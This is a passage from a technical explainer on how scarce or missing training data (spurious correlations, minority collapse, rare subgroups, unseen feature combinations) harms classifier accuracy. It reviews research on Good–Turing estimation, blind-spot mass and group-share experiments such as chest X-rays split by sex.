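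Li and colleagues also trained both types of classifier from scratch on Waterbirds. The ordinary classifier got 32.2% of the worst group right and the generative one got 79.4%. The generative classifier's lead in overall accuracy was much smaller, at 96.8% against 88.8%. Both were trained on data with the same 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so the number of rare examples did not by itself determine how well the model handled them.

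Larger networks can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes and gave every group equal weight in the loss, however few examples it had. On CelebA, the smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks large enough to fit all the training data were wrong on more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error was 26.6% with the best small model and at least 42.4% with models that fitted all the training data. Without the equal weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

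Their explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset of 3,000 training examples, each with a core feature that reflects the label and a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature is so noisy that even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of examples wrong. A model that uses the core feature must therefore memorise about 480 examples, while one that uses the spurious feature must memorise only the 300 exceptions. The large models used the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues then made the spurious feature agree with the label only half the time, so that a model using it would have to memorise 1,500 examples. In that setting, the large models did better on the worst group than the small ones.

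They also proved a version of this for logistic regression with many extra noise features, which the model can use to memorise examples. When a linear rule can fit all the training data, gradient descent converges in direction to the rule that does so with the smallest weights. Every memorised example needs additional weight, which leads to two bounds on the sum of the squared weights:

using only the spurious feature: at most γ₁² + γ₂ × (number of minority examples) / σ²

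using only the core feature: at least γ₃ × (number of all examples) / σ²

The γs are constants and σ² measures the size of the noise features. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut needs less weight, so the model learns it. The theorem covers an extreme case, with a nearly noise-free spurious feature and at most one minority example in 2,001. A large enough model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. In a comparable case, a model with no noise features, which therefore cannot memorise examples, misclassifies less than a quarter.

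Testing on held-out data won't discourage shortcuts, because the spurious correlation holds there too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data comes from the training distribution.

### The outputs for rare classes can merge

When whole classes are rare, a network can lose the ability to tell them apart. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights, called a vector, for each class. The network turns the input into another list of numbers, called a representation, and scores each class by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If two classes have the same vector, they get the same score for every input.

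With equally many examples in each class, long training tends to spread these vectors as far apart as possible. For ten classes, every pair ends up about 96° apart. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when some classes are common, with n_A examples each, and the others are rare, with n_B each. It finds that the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the ratio R = n_A/n_B grows, and become identical once R passes a threshold. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes equal probability. The paper calls this minority collapse.

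Their theorem covers the limit of extreme imbalance. If w_k and w_m are the vectors of any two rare classes, then

w_k − w_m → 0 as R → ∞

The proof replaces the network with a simpler model, under these assumptions:

- The representation of each training example can take any value, as if the earlier layers could produce whatever the last layer needs.
- The average squared lengths of the vectors and representations have fixed upper limits, which stand in for weight decay.
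- The loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for classification, and training finds its lowest possible value.
- The number of classes of each type stays fixed, and a representation has at least as many numbers as there are classes.

The collapse happens because the vectors in the network's last layer are limited in length. Common classes account for most of the average loss, so separating them from each other lowers it more than separating rare classes does.

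Fang and colleagues found the finite ratio at which vectors become identical by solving the simplified model numerically, and Hong and Ling later derived its exact value. The theorem itself doesn't show that such a ratio exists. Real networks also collapsed. In ResNet18, trained with seven common and three rare classes, the vectors merged at a ratio of 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and at 5,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. Those ratios left only two images per rare class in FashionMNIST and one in CIFAR-10, so full collapse took extreme imbalance in this network. But stronger weight decay makes the vectors merge at lower ratios, and they start to move together well before they merge.

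In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept five or six training images in each rare class and enlarged the common classes, from the same size as the rare ones to 1,000 times as large. Accuracy on the rare classes fell as the common classes grew. Noisy estimates can't explain this drop, because the number of rare examples stayed the same. In one case, the network mistook so many rare items for common ones that its accuracy on the rare classes was 5.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

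*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar representations, when the classes are imbalanced enough. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss within each class first and then across classes. It proves that the best solution then spreads the vectors evenly again, as long as every class has at least one example. If several classes have no examples, their vectors still merge, so the change removes this problem for weakspots but not for blindspots. However, the result concerns the training examples, and a class with a single example can still have a noisy estimate.

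### Four types of shift, one with probability zero

The mechanisms so far are about training. Yang and colleagues instead classify what is uneven in the data. They describe an input x by its core features, which identify the label y, and an attribute a, such as the background or the lighting. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same between training and deployment. The second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. Unevenness in the second or third factor gives four basic types of shift:

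| Type | In the training data | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | P(a \| y, core) ≫ P(a \| core) | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | P(a \| y, core) ≫ P(a′ \| y, core) | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | P(y) ≫ P(y′) | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalisation | P(a \| y, core) = 0 for some a | P(a \| y, core) > 0 |

The symbol ≫ means "much greater than", a′ is another value of the attribute and y′ is another label.

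The first three types are forms of scarcity. In attribute imbalance, one value of the attribute is rare, such as night for the pedestrian detector. In class imbalance, a label is rare, and in a spurious correlation, a combination of label and attribute is rare, such as waterbirds on land. As long as their probability is above 0, these rare inputs are in support. In attribute generalisation, the probability is 0, so the inputs are out of support and form a blindspot.

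The earlier example, in which 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs were outdoors, shows how the formula behaves as a probability falls to 0. Suppose there are equally many cats and dogs, and a photo shows an animal outdoors that is too blurry to identify, so the first factor is 1. For "cat", the second factor is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the third is 0.5, so the probability is 10%. If the training data had outdoor dogs but no outdoor cats, the second factor would be 0, and so would the probability of a cat. If it had no outdoor photos at all, the second factor would be 0/0, which is undefined, so the training data would not determine the answer, as with the toy detector in snow.

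The formula uses probabilities rather than numbers of examples, so it leaves out the noise from small samples. Knowing the type of shift also doesn't identify the mechanism that causes the errors. A model could do poorly on night images because its estimates are noisy, because those images make up a small share of the loss, or both.

Real datasets often combine several types. Yang and colleagues describe Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and six attributes, has attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation. Its largest group has 811 training images and its smallest has none.

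## Where a weakspot ends and a blindspot begins

NICO++ has an empty group only because researchers sorted its images by class and attribute together. If they had sorted by class alone, the same gap would have been a thinly covered part of a class with plenty of other images. Researchers have to decide how to group inputs before they can count examples, and how many examples are enough before they can call a group scarce.

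### Sorting inputs into kinds

Suppose the pedestrian detector's 10,000 training images include buses by day and 100 night scenes, but no bus at night. Once deployed, it receives an image of someone stepping out from behind a bus at night.

| How we sort the images | The new photo's kind | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Street scenes | 10,000 | Neither |
| By lighting | Night scenes | 100 | Weakspot, if the detector is unreliable at night |
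| By lighting and vehicle | Night scenes with a bus | 0 | Blindspot |
| By exact pixels | This photo | 0 | Blindspot |

Every row uses the same detector and photo. Under the finest sorting, practically every new photo is a blindspot, so the label doesn't indicate risk, while the coarsest sorting rules out blindspots among street photos altogether. The number of kinds also grows quickly as features are added. Ten features with four values each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds, and 10,000 images can cover less than 1% of them. Merging kinds can only raise the number of examples per kind, as Pal and colleagues point out, so the share of the input that is thinly covered under a coarse sorting is a minimum for the share under a finer one.

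Feldman's theory of memorisation suggests treating inputs as one kind if learning from one of them helps the model with the others. Sorting by exact pixels is too fine by this criterion, because training on one photo helps with almost identical ones. The category "street scenes" is too coarse if adding daytime images does little for accuracy at night. Which inputs count as one kind depends on the model as well as the data, and checking this takes extra training runs.

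### How many examples are enough

Once the kinds are fixed, a kind with no examples is a blindspot, and a kind with at least one example but too few is a weakspot. It is harder to decide how many examples are enough. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) suggests about 30, partly because a guideline from survey research recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. Pal and colleagues used a threshold of 150 in one analysis of motion-sensor data, so forward falls, with 122 recordings, counted as under-covered. With a threshold of 100, forward falls would have counted as covered.

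No single number of examples will suit every kind of input. Researchers at the University of York trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones after discarding about 80% of the images of one digit. They did this 30 times for each digit. Every digit was more likely to be misclassified when it was rare than when it was common, but the error rate rose by a factor of 1.6 for zeros and 5.1 for nines. The increase may be larger for nines partly because a nine can look like a four, which is even.

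### Familiar features in a new combination

The bus at night is a blindspot if we sort by combination, but the detector has seen both buses and night scenes. Whether that helps depends on how the network represents them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, study the case in which the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector for each feature. Under that condition,

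bus at night = bus by day + car at night − car by day

because the "day" and "car" vectors cancel out. The training data contains everything on the right-hand side, so it determines the left-hand side too. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations add up like this, and the feature vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each feature value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the unseen combinations right.

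Networks don't always learn such representations. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to name two features of each picture, such as colour and digit. With three values for each feature, they trained on six of the nine combinations and tested on the other three. Accuracy was close to 100% on the familiar combinations, but digit recognition fell by around 78% on the new ones. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one feature fell less, by between 3% and 17%.

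Accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60–80% even with up to four times as many images of the same combinations. The test was very hard because each colour appeared with only one shape in training. A network could fit every training image by working out the colour from the shape, and more images of the same combinations would not make this less likely.

More combinations did help:

| Share of combinations in the training data | Accuracy on the unseen combinations |
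|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About the same as guessing |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose the best version of each network. But the figures fit what Plumb and colleagues found when they removed groups of synthetic images from the training data. Accuracy did not fall, since over 90% of the combinations remained.

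Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, increased the number of category-viewpoint combinations in the training data while keeping the number of images fixed. One of their datasets had photos of toy buses, cars, planes and other vehicles from six directions. Each added combination removed a blindspot but left fewer images for the others. Accuracy fell somewhat on the combinations in the training data and rose substantially on those that were missing. When the number of images is fixed, it can therefore be better to spread them over more combinations.

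The share of combinations a model must see in training varies a lot between tasks. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators trained on 75% of colour and shape combinations got both right for every combination left out of training. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that single-object tests like this cover the combinations more densely than real data does. In that paper's tests with several objects, accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were held out, especially for spatial relations.

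*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested a robot trained to pick up named objects, each of which appeared in only three of the workspace's five regions during training. The robot succeeded 44% of the time when an object was in one of its usual regions and 0% of the time when it was in one of the other two, although training had included every object and every region. The robot had apparently learned where each object tends to be.

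How much a missing combination harms a model can also depend on the model's architecture. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and found that a design built to keep features separate improved accuracy on new combinations by 23% over the baselines.

### Near-duplicates and copies

Two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart differ in many pixels. Suppose one is in the training data and the other appears in deployment. If we require an exact pixel match, the second frame counts as a blindspot, even though the detector will almost certainly treat the two alike.

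Distance deals with this case better than exact matching. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, asks how likely a new input is to lie farther than some radius r from every training example. With a radius of zero, nearly every photo is new, and with a large enough radius none is. The radius, like the fineness of the sorting, therefore determines what counts as new, and someone has to choose it. They also have to choose how to measure distance. Two frames from a parked car may be nearly identical except that a child has stepped off the kerb in the second, which changes the right answer.

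Distance also doesn't divide inputs into separate kinds. Photo A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are far apart, as in a series of photos taken from noon to midnight.

Conversely, 100 copies of one night image add 100 examples to a simple count but give the model only one scene to learn from. In the earlier example of pedestrians' brightness, the average over 100 independent night images was off by about 2 units. The average over 100 copies of one image is off by about 20, the same as for a single image. Copies do give the scene 100 times the weight in the training loss, which can help when a kind is scarce and the model neglects it, but they don't make the model's estimate of that kind any less noisy. A measure of how well the data covers a kind should therefore count the 100 copies as one example.

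### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Good–Turing estimation estimates how often a model will meet kinds of examples that nobody has recorded by counting the kinds that were recorded exactly once. Alan Turing's team found the method while breaking the Enigma code in the Second World War, and Turing's co-worker I. J. Good later showed that its bias is small.

Take one example out of a dataset of n examples and check whether its kind still appears among the rest. It will be missing only if the example was the sole one of its kind. If f₁ is the number of kinds with one example, this happens for f₁ of the n examples. The removed example is like a new input arriving after the others, so

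share of new inputs from unseen kinds ≈ f₁/n

On average, this estimate is too high by less than 1/n, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

The same argument works for scarce kinds. Let f_j be the number of kinds with exactly j examples. Together they contain j × f_j examples, and removing any one of these leaves j − 1 of its kind. The removed examples with fewer than t others of their kind are therefore the ones from kinds with at most t examples:

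share from kinds seen fewer than t times ≈ (1 × f₁ + 2 × f₂ + … + t × f_t)/n

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, with 50 kinds seen once, 30 seen twice and 20 seen three times. The estimated share of new inputs from unseen kinds is 50/1,000, or 5%. The estimated share from kinds seen fewer than three times is (50 + 60 + 60)/1,000, or 17%. Observed frequencies give a lower figure:

| Times the kind appears in the data | Share of the dataset | Good–Turing estimate for new inputs |
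|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Fewer than 3 in total | 11% | 17% |

If three examples were enough for the model to be reliable, about 5% of inputs would fall in blindspots and 12% in weakspots. In the long-tail example from the first section, about 368 of the rare kinds had one example in a dataset of 10,000, so Good–Turing estimation gives an unseen share of 3.7%. This matches the figure calculated in that section from the true probabilities.

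Good–Turing estimation needs examples drawn independently from the distribution the model will face. If a company collects all its images where it never snows, the number of kinds seen once gives no information about snow. The method can measure the gaps that chance leaves in a sample, but not those that come from collecting data in the wrong place. Duplicates also make the estimate too low. If someone duplicates each of the 50 lone examples above, f₁ falls from 50 to 0 and the estimated unseen share falls to zero, although the dataset covers nothing new.

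Maurer extends the estimate to distances by counting the examples with no other example within radius r. The typical error is at most √(7/n), or about 2.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples. This is a worst-case limit, but an estimate of 1% could still be far off in relative terms.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal and colleagues apply these ideas to deployed models. They define blind-spot mass as the probability that an input belongs to a kind with fewer than τ examples, where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses:

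B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all kinds x with fewer than τ examples

The motion-sensor data from the first section consists of 1,533 five-second recordings of two people. Pal and colleagues sort the recordings into 14 kinds, then 44, then 78, and the average number per kind falls from about 110 to 35 and then 20. Blind-spot mass at a given threshold rises with each finer split, although the recordings stay the same. Each recording overlaps the next by half, so they are far from independent.

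In two other analyses, Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of the probability lies in kinds with fewer than five examples. One used 1,674 motion recordings from an industry partner, which they sorted more finely than the recordings above. The other used 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They argue that similar results in such different fields show a general property of deployed systems.

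The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the hospital data, 95% means that 261 of the 275 admissions were in diagnoses with fewer than five examples. Only 14 admissions remain, so at most two diagnoses had five or more. Spreading 275 admissions over a long list of diagnosis codes will produce a high percentage in almost any hospital. The percentage would be lower with far more admissions or broader categories.

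Pal and colleagues also present Good–Turing estimation as the basis of their measure, but they calculated their results from observed frequencies. These give every unseen kind a probability of zero, which *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* warns against, so the published figures describe only scarcity. With a threshold of one, blind-spot mass should be the share of inputs in blindspots, but this calculation gives zero for any dataset. With a threshold of five, it gives (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄)/n, which is the Good–Turing estimate for kinds seen fewer than four times rather than fewer than five.

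They also derive what they call a coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling. It is the weighted sum from the first section, with the inputs divided into well-covered kinds and thinly covered kinds, which have a share of B. This sum is an identity that holds for any division of the inputs into two groups. It becomes a ceiling only if there is also a limit on accuracy for the thinly covered kinds. If B is 95% and the model is always right on the other 5%, a limit of 50% on the thinly covered kinds caps overall accuracy at 52.5%, and a limit of 90% caps it at 90.5%. This limit can't be inferred from B alone, because models sometimes do well on kinds they have never seen.

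### Maximal uncovered patterns

Measuring blind-spot mass requires one fixed way of sorting the data, but Asudeh and colleagues search many at once and report the broadest gaps. They describe a group by a pattern, such as "Hispanic, widowed, any sex, any age", and call the pattern uncovered if fewer examples match it than a chosen threshold. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if dropping any one of its conditions makes it covered. If there are too few widowed Hispanic people, the method doesn't also list widowed Hispanic women and widowed Hispanic men separately.

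They tried this on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,889 people with criminal records, using sex, four age ranges, four categories of race and seven of marital status, with a threshold of 10. Each value on its own, such as "widowed", had enough examples, but they still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined only two attributes. The dataset had just two widowed Hispanic people, and both had reoffended several times, so a model could easily learn that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

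The method reduces the grain problem but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to choose the attributes and discard impossible combinations, and a pattern with no examples gets the same label as one with nine. The list also doesn't show how often each pattern will occur in use. In *Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (Parthasarathy and Johansson, 2020), engineers write down the range of conditions they expect a dataset to cover, much as others do for driving data, and compare it with the range the data does cover. The paper's overlap index ignores how many examples each value has, so it can reveal a blindspot but not a weakspot.

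Asudeh and colleagues also tested whether low counts predict errors. They trained a decision tree, a simpler model than a neural network, to predict who had reoffended. Its predictions were right for 76% of people overall, but for fewer than half of Hispanic women when the training data included no Hispanic women. Accuracy for Hispanic women rose as the researchers added up to 80 of their records, with smaller gains after about 40. The test set had only 20 Hispanic women, so each one changed the group's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

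They then removed two other groups from the training data. Accuracy was 39% for women in the "other races" category and 59% for men in the same category. Both groups had zero examples, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Asudeh and colleagues attribute it to the men being more similar to the people who remained in the data.

### Distance in the model's representation

Similarity to the training examples, measured in the network's own representation, may therefore predict errors better than the number of examples of each kind that people have named. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) makes the related claim that a group's share of the data has more effect when the representation separates the groups clearly.

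Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, propose a commonality score based on the network's second-to-last layer. They first count how many training images of each class activate each unit in that layer. For a new image that the network puts in some class,

score = (sum of that class's counts for the units the image activates) / (sum of its counts for all units)

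Suppose the layer has three units, and training images of cats activated them 900, 500 and 100 times. An image that the network labels "cat" scores 1,400/1,500, or 93%, if it activates the first two units, and 7% if it activates only the third.

Paterson and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits and on photos of cats and dogs. Images with unusually low scores were more often misclassified:

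| Test images | Error rate overall | Error rate for unusually low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 10.5% | 20.5% |

They then asked nine small groups of volunteers how the lowest-scoring images differed from the highest-scoring ones. Eight groups noticed fours with a closed, triangular top, six noticed sevens with a bar through the stem, and six noticed light-coloured cats. All three were rare in the training data. Triangular fours made up 6% of the fours, barred sevens 13% of the sevens, and light-coloured cats an estimated 10% or less of the cats. Unlike counting patterns, this method does not require anyone to list the kinds in advance. When the researchers looked at a random set of misclassified cats instead, light-coloured ones no longer stood out.

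Adding 705 pictures of light-coloured cats to the training data reduced errors from 526 to 484 out of 4,989. Nearly all of the improvement was on dogs, and the number of misclassified cats fell only from 224 to 222. Among the cats with unusually low scores, the network now got right nine of the 19 it had previously got wrong, but it misclassified two others that it had previously got right.

The score treats units separately and ignores unusual combinations of them, so an image that activates every unit gets the highest possible score, however strange it is. Duplicating training images can also change scores without adding any new handwriting. When Paterson and colleagues added 1,000 extra copies of triangular fours to the training data, the number of closed fours among the 25 lowest-scoring fours fell from eight to four.

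Counting within a representation can combine the two views. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, did this with six small tabular datasets on subjects such as wine and rice. They compared the combinations of features in the training data with those in correctly and incorrectly classified test data. The gap between the correctly and incorrectly classified data was larger in a learned representation than with the original features in 10 of 18 comparisons, and at least as large in 15.

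This only weakly supports the representation view, because Cody and Freeman learned the representations from all the data, including the test examples and their labels, and used the best of three methods in each comparison. The misclassified examples were also usually the smaller group, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations even if its members are ordinary.

Representations also come from a network trained on the incomplete data. A detector that never saw snow may give a snowy street almost the same representation as a dry one. This is harmless if the snow makes no difference to the answer. But if snow hides the lower half of a pedestrian and the network doesn't register it, the image's representation will be close to those of the training images even though the detector is likely to fail. Distance alone can't distinguish these two cases.

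## How accuracy changes with a group's share of the training data

When Asudeh and colleagues added records of Hispanic women to their training data, both the group and the whole dataset grew, and accuracy could have risen for either reason. Researchers can separate the two effects by fixing the total number of training examples and changing only the group's share, called its allocation. For the pedestrian detector, they would train one version on 10,000 daytime images, another on 9,000 daytime and 1,000 night images, and so on up to 10,000 night images. Night is a blindspot in the first version and may be a weakspot in the next few. Each added night image replaces a daytime one, so the change in accuracy also depends on how much the removed daytime images had helped.

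### Chest X-rays with 0% to 100% women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, ran this experiment on a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The sets of men's and women's images contained the same number of cases of each condition, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

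They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Networks trained only on men had a consistently lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The average AUC for a sex was still significantly lower when 25% of the images came from that sex than when 50% did, but it did not differ significantly between 50% and 100%. A quarter of this dataset is thousands of images, far more than the thresholds of 30 or 150 examples in the previous section. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, another large X-ray dataset.

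### Equal shares and unequal results

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, returned to the same two datasets with a different design:

| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the training images | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Images per patient | All | One, showing the disease if possible |
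| Networks | One for all 14 diseases | One for each disease |
| Disease rates | Same number of cases for each sex | Could differ between the sexes |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |

They used one image per patient because some patients had far more images than others, up to 184 in the NIH data, and could dominate training. They also suspected that many images labelled "no finding" showed a disease.

*Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as a case where a larger share of women had little or no effect on women's results. Weng and colleagues themselves found that the share did affect the results, strongly for some diseases, but didn't fully explain the gap between women and men. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the networks did better on men in the NIH data at every share of women, including 100%, but better on women in CheXpert.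 If unequal shares were the only cause, the sex with more training images would always have had better results, and in most cases it didn't.

AUC for women can rise with their share of the training data and still stay below AUC for men, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly measured the rise, while Weng and colleagues mainly looked for the cause of the gap.

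One suspected cause was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes as a difficulty for human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the network was trained on, so the test data caused at least part of the gap.

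*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In both datasets, networks did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax or a drain but not both. If such cases are more common among one sex in a test set, the network will do worse on that sex even when both sexes have equal shares of the training data.

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, found no clear effect of sex on the detection of COVID-19. They tried 11 ratios of women to men, and average accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. But this is weak evidence that women's share doesn't matter:

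- They changed the ratio only among the 700 COVID-19 images. The 700 comparison images always showed equally many women and men.
- Their main results combine both sexes, so a fall for women could have cancelled out a rise for men.
- The COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and the comparison images from another dataset. A network could have learned to tell the sources apart, which would work equally well for both sexes.

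Age had a more consistent effect. Models trained on a single age range were more accurate for patients closer to that range, although the differences were not large.

### A scaling law for group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the number of training examples:

error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

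- n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups.
- σ² sets how much error comes from having few examples of the group itself, and p sets how quickly this part shrinks as n_g grows.
- τ² and q do the same for the total, since examples from other groups can also help.
- δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

All five constants can differ between groups. If a separate model handles each group, τ is 0 because the other groups' data has no effect. If the groups are irrelevant to the task and the model treats them alike, σ is 0 and only the total amount of training data matters.

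Suppose the pedestrian detector's error at night follows this law with σ² = 2, τ² = 1, δ = 2% and both exponents equal to 0.5. With 10,000 training images in total:

| Night images | Error from few night images | Error from limited total | Remaining error | Total error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 1% | 2% | 23.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 1% | 2% | 9.3% |
| 5,000 | 2.8% | 1% | 2% | 5.8% |
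| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1% | 2% | 5.0% |

Raising a group's share of the training data from 1% to 10% reduces error by 13.7 points, while raising it from 50% to 100% reduces error by only 0.8. The chest X-ray results follow the same pattern, with worse performance at a 25% share and no detectable gain above 50%.

The law can't usefully predict the error rate on a blindspot. As n_g approaches 0, the first term grows without limit, but a real error rate can't exceed 100% and may be low if the other groups resemble the missing one. Rolf and colleagues apply the law only above a minimum group size, which ranges from 50 to 2,500 examples across their datasets.

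They fitted it to five datasets, including these three:

| Dataset and group | σ | p | τ | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| ISIC, aged 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| ISIC, under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
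| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | about 0 |

The CIFAR-4 task is to tell things that move through the air from things that move on land in small photos. ISIC consists of photos of skin lesions, some cancerous. The Goodreads task is to predict a book's rating from the text of a review. Each dataset measures error differently, so σ, τ and δ are not comparable between them, but the exponents show how fast each term shrinks. Doubling the number of animal photos cuts the first term by 28%. Doubling the number of fantasy reviews cuts it by only 1.4%, and most of the benefit of adding them comes from the larger total number of reviews.

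### Where the law is unreliable

Quite different constants can fit the same results. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of σ is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69, and the estimate of δ is about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Rolf and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the individual values. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the law to chest X-rays, they got a τ of 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746 for one sex. They suggest the fit failed because accuracy hardly changed with the group's share.

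Rolf and colleagues also tested whether the law can guide data collection. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the law and calculated which mix of the two in a new training set would minimise the larger of the two groups' errors. Over ten trials, this mix gave a lower average worst-group error than equal shares or the population's proportions.

But the recommended share for the same genre varied a lot between trials. It ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. A developer planning the larger set from a single pilot sample could therefore have been told to use almost any share.

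More data from another group can also worsen performance, which the law rules out. About 44% of the ISIC training images came from a study called SONIC, and all showed harmless lesions. When Rolf and colleagues removed those images, AUC on the other studies' images rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though the training set shrank by 7,401 images. The removal also changed the proportion of cancers in the training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

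### Eleven allocations in four datasets

Alloula and colleagues asked why a group's share matters much more in some cases than in others. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on new sets of fixed size. For each pair of groups, they made 11 such sets, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Fine-tuning examples |
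|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, coloured red or green | Is the digit odd or even? | Small image network | 24,000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Does a chest X-ray show fluid around the lungs? | DenseNet121 | 22,353 |
| HAM10000 | Is a skin lesion malignant? | Vision transformer | 3,184 |
| Civil_comments | Is an online comment toxic? | BERT, a language model | 24,000 |

The researchers split each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as by sex, by age or by the angle of the X-ray. They varied each group's share of the training data and fine-tuned nine models for each share. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Then they fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share and averaged the two groups' slopes. An average slope of 0.05 means that accuracy on a group rises by an average of 5 percentage points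 as its share goes from 0% to 100%.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned only the network's last layer and left the rest unchanged. They also tried fine-tuning the whole network. Some of the slopes, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | The two groups | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women and men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Under 60 and over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
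| MIMIC-CXR | Side and front views | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| HAM10000 | Women and men | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| HAM10000 | Sources of the images | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| HAM10000 | Random halves | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Civil_comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Civil_comments | Random halves | −0.1 | 0.8 |

When a group is a randomly chosen half of the data, its share of the training data should not affect accuracy, so the slopes of −1.0 and 0.8 indicate how much noise to expect in those two datasets.

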